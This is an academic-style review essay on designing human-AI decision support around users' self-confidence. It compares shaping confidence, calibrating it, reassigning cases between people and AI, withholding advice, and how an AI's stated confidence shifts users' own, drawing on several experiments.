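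Telling people how accurate the AI is, instead of changing their self-confidence, may not be enough to change their habits. The workers in Almog's study knew the AI's accuracy and still kept too many of their own answers. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, confident participants who disagreed with an AI described as 80% accurate accepted its advice only 29.8% of the time.

Calibration is also harder for people than shaping, because they have to learn from their own record, which Cau and Spano's participants largely failed to do. Shaping only requires the designer to have some way to change how confident they feel.

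A supporter could add that interfaces already change people's confidence, even when no one intends it. Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned participants to receive AI advice on their event plans or no advice, and those who received it gained more confidence in themselves. Biswas and colleagues warn that opaque feedback, overassertive suggestions or calling the model an "expert" may instead erode self-confidence and push users towards over-reliance. If design partly determines people's starting level of confidence, designers have a reason to choose that level deliberately. However, they could still choose the accurate level, so the argument supports calibration just as well.

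### How the model works

Takayanagi and colleagues start from the threshold rule and add a function for where a person's confidence, c, comes from:

c = F(x, θ)

Here x stands for the features of the task, such as the wording of a document, and θ for the traits of the person, such as age or financial experience. A designer can't change someone's age or experience before the next decision, and so has to shape that person's confidence by changing x.

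For each case, a working system would have to predict the user's confidence, estimate whether the user or the AI is more likely to be right, and, if the user's confidence is on the wrong side of the cut-off τ, change the task enough to move it across. The researchers tested whether confidence is predictable and looked for a feature that could move it. They give no method for estimating who is right in a particular case, which a system would need in order to choose between raising and lowering the user's confidence.

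Under the threshold rule, the exact level of confidence doesn't matter as long as it is on the correct side of τ. Real behaviour seems more gradual. In the small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of disagreements at the lowest of five confidence levels and in 35.9% at the highest. A designer could therefore expect lowering someone's confidence to make them more likely to accept the AI's answer, but couldn't be sure they would accept it in any one case.

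### The stock-forecasting experiment

To measure how much shaping might achieve, Takayanagi and colleagues had 121 people in the UK forecast share prices using summaries of earnings calls, the meetings in which a company's managers discuss results and plans with analysts. The researchers took summaries by Reuters journalists for 20 companies and wrote a positive, a neutral and a negative version of each, keeping the facts the same and removing the company's name. The excerpts averaged 51 words.

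For each company, participants read one randomly chosen version of an excerpt and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over three days. They answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise). The sign of the answer was the forecast, and its distance from zero counted as self-confidence. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, with a stated accuracy randomly set to 51% or 80%, and set the slider again. This produced 2,420 decisions.

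The main measure was the acceptance rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's answer. The researchers counted confidence as high if it was above the sample median.

| Confidence in own forecast | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% | 23.2% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% | 42.3% |

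People who felt unsure accepted advice from an AI described as barely better than a coin toss more often than confident people accepted advice from one described as right four times in five. The stated accuracy made a significant difference only to the confident group. This supports the view that describing an AI accurately won't by itself correct how much people rely on it.

Yet even the unsure participants kept their own forecast in more than half of their disagreements. If the threshold rule held strictly and τ were near the median, they would have switched every time. Something other than low confidence must also have influenced them, perhaps distrust of the AI or reluctance to change an answer.

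### What "nearly 50%" measures

Takayanagi and colleagues state in their abstract that shaping can improve the human-AI team's performance by nearly 50%. This figure comes from a scenario analysis in which they split the acceptance rates by whether the AI was right.

| When the two disagreed and the AI was... | Acceptance at high confidence | Acceptance at low confidence | Change the researchers calculate |
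|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% more acceptance if confidence goes from high to low |
| Wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% | 51.6% less acceptance if confidence goes from low to high |

For the top row, "nearly 50%" is the relative difference between two acceptance rates, (0.412 − 0.279) / 0.279 ≈ 0.476. The absolute difference is 13.3 percentage points. The figure does not measure a rise in joint accuracy, which the paper never reports. It covers only cases where the person and the AI began with different answers and the AI was right, so its effect on accuracy would depend on how common those cases are.

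The two rows also support opposite interventions. Unsure participants accepted right advice 13.3 points more often than confident participants did, but they also accepted wrong advice 22.3 points more often. Unsure participants accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, whereas confident participants accepted right advice more often. Lowering everyone's confidence would therefore give up what little ability these participants had to tell good advice from bad.

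To get both benefits, the designer would need to know when the AI was wrong. But then the designer could correct or withhold the AI's answer, and wouldn't need to change anyone's self-confidence. I think this is the most serious problem with the proposal.

Defenders can reply that designers often know only general facts, such as that an AI does badly in unusual markets, and can't use them to correct its individual answers. They can also reply that a person has to make the final decision anyway. Takayanagi and colleagues note that safety, ethical and legal obligations make full automation problematic in finance and healthcare. Both replies have some merit, but they support a much narrower case for shaping confidence than the scenario analysis suggests.

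That analysis also assumes that a person whose confidence falls will start to behave like people who were already unsure. The experiment can't show this, because it didn't randomly assign confidence or test an intervention to shape it. As in the earlier correlational studies, temperament or easier material could explain part of the difference between confident and unsure people, so lowering people's confidence might change their acceptance rate much less than the comparison implies.

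The slider may also exaggerate the link between confidence and rejecting advice. Suppose two participants forecast a rise, one at 10 and the other at 90, and the AI predicts a fall. If both move their sliders 20 points towards the AI, the first ends at −10 and counts as accepting the advice, while the second ends at 70 and counts as rejecting it. Confident participants would have lower acceptance rates even if everyone gave the advice the same weight. Asking for the forecast and the confidence separately would avoid this.

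### Predicting who will be unsure

A system that changes a document's wording has to do so before the user reads it, so it can't rely on the user's own report of their confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues therefore trained simple machine-learning models to predict whether a participant's confidence would be above or below the median. The models used the participant's demographic and financial traits, the assigned sentiment and a numerical representation of the text.

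The best model, a small neural network, was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that predicted high confidence for positive or negative wording and low confidence for neutral wording was right 55.4% of the time. The network was right about 63% of the time with only the personal traits or only the task features, so using both improved its predictions.

These results show that confidence isn't random, but a system that relied on them would misjudge about one user in three. It might reassure someone who was already too sure. It could also do worse with new users. The researchers split their data at random, and if they split it by decision, as their description suggests, most participants had decisions in both the training set and the test set. A model could then learn that people of a certain age and investing experience tend to be confident, when only one participant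 fits that description. A fairer test would use participants and companies that weren't in the training set.

### Rewording the text

Since the designer can only change the task, Takayanagi and colleagues looked for a feature of the text that affects confidence. They chose sentiment because changing the facts could make the material less objective and trustworthy. They cite Griffin and Tversky (1992) to support the idea that confidence depends on impressions as well as facts.

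Participants were more confident after reading positive or negative versions than neutral ones, and most confident after positive ones. Because the versions were assigned at random, this is reasonable evidence that wording affected the confidence people reported on the slider. The researchers also scored each text by subtracting its share of negative words from its share of positive words, using a dictionary made for financial documents. Sentiment strength, in either direction, had a correlation of 0.22 with confidence. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in confidence, so adjusting it alone would give a designer very little control.

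It is also unclear whether the wording changed people's confidence in a forecast or the forecast itself. Imagine an investor who would put the slider at 10 after reading a neutral summary. If a positive version moves her to 40, her measured confidence rises by 30 points because she now thinks better of the company. If a negative version moves her to −30, her measured confidence rises by 20 points, from 10 to 30, even though she has reversed her forecast. The slider can't be used to distinguish greater trust in one's own judgment from a stronger opinion about the shares, and the paper doesn't report how often each version led people to predict a rise or a fall.

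Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that expressions of certainty might work better, since "it will definitely rise" could make readers surer than "it might rise". But these sentences make different claims about the future, so replacing one with the other would be hard to reconcile with the aim of leaving the facts unchanged.

The same problem affects their example of how a company could use shaping. After an extreme market event, an AI's forecasts might be right only 55% of the time, while experienced analysts are right 65%. The turmoil shakes the analysts' confidence, so they defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. A system could predict which analysts will feel unsure and reword the earnings summaries to make those analysts more confident.

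If an analyst is leaning slightly towards predicting a fall, however, a more positive summary may push her towards predicting a rise. To strengthen her own judgment, the system would have to know which way she was leaning and slant the summary to match. An analyst with the opposite view would then read a different summary. Slanting the summaries this way would make them less useful as evidence, and whether it is acceptable to do so without the analysts' knowledge is a separate moral question.

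An analyst who is right 65% of the time but feels only 50% sure is under-confident. Telling her how often she is right would raise her confidence, so this example doesn't require shaping. Shaping differs from calibration only when accurate confidence leads to the wrong choice, as with the loan officer who correctly feels 70% sure and so ignores a better AI.

### Experiments that set self-confidence directly

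No published experiment seems to randomly assign people's self-confidence and then measure how they use AI advice. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 270 people, but it varied the confidence that the AI displayed, which is a less direct way to change people's self-confidence. Studies without AI show that experimenters can change self-confidence, and they give some idea of the effects.

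The clearest demonstration comes from *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence* (Van Marcke et al., 2024). Participants did three simple visual tasks, such as judging whether a field held more red or blue dots. During 120 training trials on each task, they regularly saw fake scores comparing their performance with other people's. Each person appeared to do well on one task, about average on another and badly on the third. In the 216 test trials that followed, participants received no feedback and rated their confidence after every answer.

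Average confidence on a six-point scale was 4.79 after good scores, 4.64 after average ones and 4.41 after bad ones. Accuracy did not differ detectably. The difference in confidence between good and bad scores shrank from 0.45 points in the first third of the test to 0.30 in the last, so most of the effect lasted at least 140 trials after the feedback ended.

A second experiment produced a similar result without false scores. Van Marcke et al. trained people on only an easy, average or hard version of each task and told them truthfully whether each answer was right. People trained on the easy version saw "Correct!" on 95% of trials, and those trained on the hard version saw it on 60%. On the same mixed test, people rated their confidence at 4.88 after easy training and 4.64 after hard training, again with no detectable difference in accuracy. A designer could therefore raise or lower confidence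 by choosing which true results people see.

Van Marcke et al. explain both results with a model in which people gather noisy evidence until they have enough to answer. How sure they feel depends on the evidence and on how good they believe they are at the task. In the simplest case, where all trials are equally hard, the chance of being right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vx / σ²))

where x is the evidence for the chosen answer, σ is the amount of noise and v is how quickly the person believes they pick up useful evidence. Suppose 2vx/σ² equals 1. The person will feel 73% sure. If bad scores halve their belief v, the same evidence will make them feel only 62% sure. Their actual ability to pick up evidence hasn't changed, which is why their accuracy stays the same.

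This is good evidence that one can change confidence separately from skill, as shaping requires. But this kind of feedback changes a person's confidence on the whole task. The scenario analysis required low confidence on cases where the AI was right and high confidence where it was wrong, which a general shift can't produce. A general shift would be better suited to an AI that is more accurate than its users on nearly every case, because lower confidence would then usually help.

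Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking without knowing*, came closer to testing how changing people's confidence affects their use of advice. They had 115 students play computer blackjack, with a pop-up screen of helpful hints that players could open at any time. Before the game, one group saw a graph of how far their confidence exceeded their accuracy on a blackjack quiz. The other group saw a chart of odds that looked useful but was hard to apply. On a second quiz, average confidence fell from 78% to 72% in the first group and went from 78% to 79% in the second. The share of correct answers did not differ detectably between the groups.

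The more confident group used the hints less, on a measure combining how often and how long players opened them with their own reports of using them. The effect was small, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.03, and Stone and colleagues excluded seven players, all from the less confident group, for playing too few rounds. Nearly all the change in confidence came from the graph, which was ordinary calibration feedback. Players who are told that they overrate their knowledge have a reason to consult the hints, whether or not they feel less sure on a given hand. The study therefore offers modest support for a causal effect of confidence on advice-taking, and it shows that honest feedback was enough to produce that effect.

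Higher confidence also made players less anxious and led them to bet more, an average of $67 a hand compared with $57 for the less confident players. If a company reworded summaries to stop its analysts from deferring to a weak AI, the analysts might also take larger positions.

Changing the task itself makes the results harder to interpret. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, showed 94 people photographs of coins in a glass and asked how many there were. The half who saw blurred pictures were less confident and moved 45% of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, compared with 36% for those who saw clear pictures. But their first estimates also tended to be worse, so they had good reason to rely on the adviser more. Rewording a financial summary could likewise change both how sure people feel and how good their judgment is.

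Setting people's confidence at a chosen level is harder than moving it. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* reports experiments in which manipulated feedback shifted people's confidence ratings as intended, but by much less than the feedback differed. The researchers conclude that people combine feedback with their own sense of how they are doing. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a study of when people turn to external aids, participants became less underconfident during the experiment, even in the group that received no feedback. Experience may therefore bring people's confidence closer to their real accuracy, and a designer who wants it at a different level would have to keep intervening.

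The opposite risk is that a false belief lasts too long. In the experiments in *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, participants received more positive feedback about one ability than about another. They became surer of the resulting beliefs as the task went on, and updated them much more slowly when the feedback later reversed. A designer who lowers users' confidence because today's AI is better than they are may not be able to restore it quickly when the AI fails or the users improve.

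Wolczynski and colleagues found that an AI that withheld some of its advice changed how readily people accepted the rest, with no detectable change in people's confidence in their own first answers.

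## The case for changing the AI or the division of work instead

That result suggests that designers can change how people use advice without changing how sure they feel. Supporters of the third view would therefore leave people's self-confidence as it is, even if it is inaccurate, and change the AI or the division of work instead.

### Why knowing the right target makes shaping unnecessary

To shape a loan officer's confidence about one application, as Takayanagi and colleagues propose, a system needs to estimate whether she or the AI is more likely to be right about it. An estimate good enough for that would also be good enough for choosing who decides. The designer could instead give the application to whichever of them is more likely to be right, or show her how likely each is to be right and let her choose.

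Shaping also adds a step that can fail. When the loan officer disagrees with a more accurate AI on about 72 applications, letting the AI decide them all would produce about 21 wrong decisions. Shaping can only match this if she switches to the AI's answer every time. If she switched 82% of the time, like the least confident people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and was equally likely to switch whether the AI was right or wrong, about 26 decisions would be wrong.

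The argument is weaker against calibration, which requires only a person's past record, not an estimate of who is right in a given case. But a designer who has that record could adjust the person's stated confidence instead of trying to change how confident she is. If she is right 60% of the time when she says 90%, the system can treat her 90% as 60% and compare that with the AI's accuracy. She wouldn't have to learn anything, but she would have to keep reporting her confidence honestly.

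Before they turned to calibration, Ma and colleagues built a system that came close to the open version. It estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compares interfaces that adapted to those estimates with one that showed only the AI's confidence. When the AI was wrong and less than 70% confident, people did significantly better with an interface that adapted the recommendation than with the AI's confidence alone. The advantage of an interface that adapted the workflow was only marginally significant (p = 0.088).

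### Choosing between automation and assistance

A designer can also divide the work without estimating anyone's confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky do this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026) by measuring how people respond to an AI's predictions.

Suppose people have to judge whether statements are true, and a calibrated AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. The designer shows x to people and records how often they then judge correctly. Agarwal and colleagues call this share V(x). If the AI decided alone, it would pick the more likely answer and be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The rule for dividing the work is then:

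- if V(x) is at least max(x, 1 − x), a person decides;
- otherwise, the AI decides.

A person should decide when the AI puts the chance at 50%, because the AI can then do no better than a coin toss, while the study's participants were right about 62% of the time in such cases. When the AI puts the chance at 90%, it will be right 90% of the time by itself, so it should decide if people who see that figure are right only 85% of the time.

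A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. So whenever the rule automates a case, people must be making poor use of the AI's estimate. The designer doesn't need to know whether they overrate themselves, distrust the AI or put in less effort, because V(x) includes the effects of all three.

The same measurements show how much of the AI's estimate to reveal. If the AI puts one statement at 50% and another at 90%, the system could show both figures or show 70% for both. Exact figures are better if people's average accuracy at 50% and 90% is higher than their accuracy at 70%. If this holds for every such pair, the curve V(x) is convex, and the system should always show the exact estimate. But the curve may not be convex. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua (2022), in which people did better with a less precise AI because they worked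 harder.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the policy that produced it. If that holds, one experiment can predict the results of many designs. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues first had 1,501 US adults check 30 statements each, drawn from a Wikipedia-based database in which about 65% of statements were true. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning another $20.

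Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but there were large differences depending on how certain the AI was. People did better than the AI when it put the chance that a statement was true between 33% and 69%, and worse when the AI was more certain. Plotted against the AI's stated probability, participants' accuracy formed an approximately convex curve. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design five policies and predict their accuracy, then tested them on 2,000 new participants, who checked eight statements under each policy.

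| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest and see its exact estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest without seeing its estimate for each statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough AI estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
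| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's estimate on every statement and 1.6 points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Both differences were statistically significant.

The 0.2-point difference between the top two rows was not. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, its advice on the others added almost nothing. This is good evidence for the third view, because people working without the AI's estimates never have to weigh their own answer against them. The policy also saved time. People spent an average of 16 seconds per statement, counting automated statements as zero, compared with 45 seconds when they decided every statement with the AI's exact estimate.

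The predictions were less accurate for people working without AI help, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. The gains from dividing the work were also modest, and they were found with amateurs checking neutral facts.

With a better AI, there is less to gain from leaving some decisions to people. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. With web access, the model was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy gave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its advantage over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people made every decision with the new model's help, the predicted accuracy was 83.0%, 3.4 points below the AI alone. These figures assume that people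 would respond to a given probability from the new model just as they did to one from GPT-4o.

As AI improves, letting people overrule it when they are overconfident does more harm. Correcting that overconfidence also helps more where a person has to make every decision.

### Overconfidence and distrust of the AI

People could make too little use of an AI's estimate because they overrate their own information or because they underrate the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by estimating how participants combined both sources. Their simplest version of the model is

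logit(p) = b × logit(x) + c × logit(s)

where s is the probability that a statement is true given only the person's own information, x is the AI's probability, and p is the person's final judgment. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent once the truth is known, b and c should both be 1. The participants' weights were about 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own information.

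Suppose someone's own information makes a statement 70% likely to be true, while the AI's estimate is 25%. With weights of 1, she should put the chance at 44% and call the statement false, but with the participants' weights she will put it at 62% and call it true.

In a fuller version of the model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, correcting their neglect of the AI's information by only 0.1, and using both sources perfectly by 2.2. Agarwal and colleagues calculated these figures from a fitted model and did not preregister this part of the analysis.

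An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own information a weight of 0.87. In the example above, those weights give 61%, so a radiologist would make the same mistake for a different reason. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, lowering professionals' confidence would be the wrong remedy.

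The finding about amateurs supports Ma and colleagues' claim that designers have paid too much attention to trust in the AI and too little to people's misjudgment of themselves. In principle, people who weighed the evidence correctly would do about as well as the best policy, without any automation. But the finding also supports changing the division of work, because the researchers achieved their gain by assigning cases, without correcting anyone's overconfidence. They did not test whether training could remove it.

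Exaggerating the AI's confidence to offset people's overconfidence would not work for long. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that once people learned to discount the exaggeration, they would do slightly worse than if the AI reported its actual confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) provides evidence that people can learn to adjust for an AI's confidence signals.

### Asking a second person

Some organisations want a person to approve every decision, so they can't let the AI decide alone. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. At least one person therefore always supports the final answer, but nobody has to choose between their own judgment and the AI's.

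Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The method was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When advised people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person judging independently agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right more often than not.

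The comparison favours the new method because that method uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. People who get AI advice might also do better with a second person's help. Berger and colleagues calculated the outcomes by pairing existing answers from people who had worked without AI. Someone who knows they are settling a disagreement might take more care than those people did, or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

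A second opinion is also of little use when the AI is much better than the people. The method amounts to a majority vote. If two loan officers are each right 70% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and all their errors are independent, the vote is right 84.7% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. In the datasets, the only cases where the method did worse than an AI that explained its advice were some versions of a task about detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right just 51% of the time.

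### Training the AI around people's confidence

In 2024, Mahmood and colleagues made their AI better at the cases where people feel unsure by changing how much each training example counted. Standard training gives every example the same weight. Theirs uses

w = 1 − F(C)

where C is a person's confidence on that example and F(C) is the probability that their cut-off is below C. The weight is therefore the chance that the person will take the AI's advice. If all cut-offs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a case on which people are 90% confident gets a weight of 0.1, and one on which they are 30% confident gets a weight of 0.7.

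In experiments with people, this AI led to significantly more accurate final decisions than a standard one, mainly on cases where people felt unsure. The method doesn't require people's confidence to be well calibrated, because it depends on whether they will listen to the AI, regardless of whether they should. In simulations, its advantage over an AI trained around people's accuracy was greatest when their confidence was badly calibrated. The drawback is that the method doesn't try to correct people when they are confident and wrong. Calibrating their confidence might fix some of those errors.

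Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, describe another problem. An AI that neglects the cases where people feel sure will often contradict them in those cases. People may then lose trust in it and ignore its advice even when they are unsure. In their model, confident people still follow the threshold rule, but unsure people follow the AI only with probability r, which they set equal to the share of high-confidence cases in which the AI agrees with the person. If the AI agrees with someone on 60% of those cases, she follows its advice 60% of the time when she feels unsure.

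Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single model can't be best at both winning trust and correcting errors. They therefore train two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers, including their mistakes, on cases where people are confident, and the other learns the correct answers on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to know how confident the user is.

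This adaptive ensemble was tested on images of everyday objects, which people usually recognise with confidence, and of dog breeds, which they are often unsure about. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI design | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the person with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Single model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
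| Adaptive ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report gains of "up to 9%" and 6%, which are relative improvements in the right-hand column. The ensemble was 6.0 percentage points better than the standard model and 4.2 points better than the single model trained for joint accuracy.

The researchers simulated people's decisions instead of testing live users. They collected 4,644 labels for 500 images and used them to estimate how accurate and confident people would be on the other images. The simulation assumed that agreeing with confident people makes them more willing to take advice later. The results show how well the ensemble would work if trust developed this way, but not whether it does.

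The middle column shows that the ensemble would do 7.5 points better if it made the decisions itself. Amin and colleagues stopped training their models at around human accuracy to leave room for people to contribute, but the models combined were still far more accurate than people. On these figures, the ensemble is worth using as an adviser only if a person has to make the final decision.

A related idea is to match the AI's confidence, rather than its answers, to the user's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that, for decisions with two possible outcomes, perfect alignment between the two makes learning how best to use them more efficient.

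### Withholding advice

An AI can also give people fewer recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. About half the participants got advice every time. The others got no advice on two of the middle four decisions, and had read that the AI would give recommendations only when it judged that its input would help. In fact, the software chose those two decisions at random, so that any change in behaviour would not come from better advice.

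On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation for a good option they had not picked. The researchers then compared how often people who had rated their own financial skills differently switched to that option.

| Participants | Always received advice | Sometimes received no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own skills highest (115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

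The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall in the bottom row was not significant by itself. How skilled people thought they were predicted how they responded to the missing advice, but the actual accuracy of their first answers did not.

Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest, rather than making them more receptive than before. Among those whose first answer was poor, acceptance was similar in the two conditions before any advice was withheld, at 57% and 61%. It later fell to 41% among those who always received advice and was 67% among those who sometimes received none. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constantly comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion wore the experts out. Those who sometimes received no advice reported about 20% less mental burden, but this difference accounted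 for only about 2.3 percentage points of the effect on acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

Higher acceptance is not always an improvement, because many participants were switching from one good option to the other. An exploratory analysis found a better effect on final accuracy among self-rated experts than among everyone else. But the decisions took about 15 minutes in all, and participants did not have to be financial professionals.

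These results support designing around self-confidence, because the same policy had opposite effects on people with different views of themselves. They also mean that a company could test an AI that withholds advice, find no average effect and miss that it was helping some users and putting off others.

A system could also learn when to show people information. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), a learned policy did at least as well as letting people choose when to see it. The gap in confidence between people's right and wrong answers was also larger under the learned policy, which suggests that changes to the AI can affect metacognitive sensitivity too.

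### Replies from those who would change confidence

Defenders of calibration can object that assigning cases ignores what only the person knows. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of loan applications. A loan officer is right 95% of the time about the quarter of applicants she knows personally, and 60% of the time about the rest. Her average is just under 69%, so a designer who sees only the averages will give every case to the AI and get 80% right. If she knows which of her answers are likely to be right, she can decide the cases of people she knows and take the AI's answer on the others, which makes about 84% of decisions right. The argument that a designer already knows who should decide fails here, because only the officer can tell which applicants she knows.

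The fact-checking results suggest that such knowledge sometimes adds little accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical model combining participants' own probability judgments with the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for their best policy. But participants were checking facts that anyone could look up. A doctor who has examined a patient, or a manager who has worked with a job applicant, may have much more information that the AI lacks.

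A system could ask people how sure they are and then decide whose answer to use. Agarwal and colleagues left such designs out, partly because people might exaggerate to get their way. The loan officer could claim to be 95% sure of every answer if she disliked being overruled. Calibration doesn't have this problem when she makes the final decision, since overstating her confidence would gain her nothing.

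Dividing the work also leaves people's misjudgments of their own ability uncorrected. An overconfident analyst may do well while an AI takes the cases she would get wrong, but she will be just as overconfident when the system is down or she changes jobs. If the AI handles most cases, she will also get less practice. Berger and colleagues similarly worry that ordinary AI advice may erode the skills people need to check it. Their method partly avoids this because people still judge every case themselves first.

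These designs may also change people's self-confidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that people became more confident on every task after consulting panels of three AI advisers. *As Confidence Aligns* explores how the confidence an AI displays affects the user's own. An AI trained to agree with confident users might therefore make them surer of their mistakes. In the simulation by Amin and colleagues, such agreement does no harm because confident people keep their answers anyway and their confidence never changes. Real users, however, might become more confident and then not ask for help in other cases where they otherwise would have.

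The ensemble is also meant to influence people, though not to change their confidence. It agrees with them on some cases so that they will take its advice on others. If users knew that one of the two models had learned to repeat their opinions, its agreement might no longer win their trust. Assigning cases to either people or the AI can work even if people know exactly which decisions the AI makes and why.

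Showing people whether they or the AI is more likely to be right is just as open, but it would probably change their confidence. A loan officer might think she is right on 90% of applications, then read that she is right on 60% of similar ones and the AI on 85%. If she believes these figures, her confidence will fall to a more accurate level, which is what calibration is meant to achieve.

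## How an AI's stated confidence changes the user's own

The loan officer's confidence falls in that example because the screen shows her own record. But people's confidence in their own answers may drift towards the AI's even when a screen shows only the AI's confidence and nothing about them. If so, designers who would rather change the AI than the user can't keep the user's self-confidence as it is just by not trying to change it.

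### Confidence alignment

Psychologists had already found that when two people make a series of judgments and see how sure the other is, their average confidence levels move closer together and stay closer when each goes back to working alone. Researchers call this confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* tests whether it also happens with an AI, where only the user's confidence can shift because the AI doesn't adjust to the user.

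The 270 participants, all in the United States, did the same income task as in the calibration experiments. They judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 alone again. For each profile they moved a slider that recorded both their answer and how sure they were of it, from 51% to 100%. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 profiles (80%) and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated.

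In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence for each profile before the AI's prediction appeared. Any influence of the AI's confidence on theirs therefore had to come from what they had seen on earlier profiles.

The researchers measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and 80.4%. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations from the first stage to the second. In the last stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Participants' confidence moved even though their accuracy on their own did not change significantly, staying at about 64% throughout.

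The participants' role made no detectable difference to how their confidence drifted. A third of them used the AI as an adviser and made the final decision. For another third, the software chose whichever answer came with higher confidence, and the rest only watched the AI decide. The similarity across the three groups suggests that seeing the AI's confidence figures is enough to cause the drift.

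Feedback weakened this effect. Half the participants learned after each profile whether they had been right. Their gap shrank by 0.32 standard deviations in the middle stage, compared with 0.53 for those who got no feedback. By the last stage, the gap was no longer significantly smaller than at the start for participants who got feedback, but it was still 0.41 standard deviations smaller for the rest.

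The main weakness of the experiment is that everyone saw the same AI. Most participants were less confident than it was, so anything that made people surer over 120 profiles, such as getting used to the task, would have brought them closer to the AI's 80.4%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate alignment from other causes of rising confidence. They note that some people who began more confident than the AI became less so. But people whose average confidence is unusually high in one stage will tend to have a less extreme average in the next, whatever they see in between. The effect of feedback doesn't show that alignment was the cause either, since telling people that they are wrong a third of the time should limit any rise in their confidence, whatever its cause.

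A group that worked with an AI showing 60% confidence would have been a better test of whether alignment or practice made people surer. That group should have become less sure if alignment is the cause, but surer like everyone else if practice is. Alignment is still the more likely explanation because it fits the research on pairs of people, but the size of its effect in this experiment is uncertain.

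### Who becomes worse calibrated

Moving towards the AI's confidence can make a person better or worse calibrated, depending on where they start. *As Confidence Aligns* divides users into four types by comparing their confidence with their own accuracy and with the AI's confidence.

| The user's confidence is... | Participants in the middle stage | Effect of moving towards the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
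| Above their accuracy and above the AI's confidence | 25 | Better calibration |
| Above their accuracy but below the AI's confidence | 201 | Worse calibration |
| Below their accuracy but above the AI's confidence | 0 | Worse calibration |
| Below their accuracy and below the AI's confidence | 44 | Better calibration, until their confidence passes their accuracy |

Someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points. If her confidence drifts toward the AI's and reaches 76%, she will be overconfident by 12 points, even though the AI's own figures are accurate. The same AI would help someone equally accurate but 90% confident by lowering her confidence. Nobody was both underconfident and more confident than the AI, because that would require an accuracy above 80.4%.

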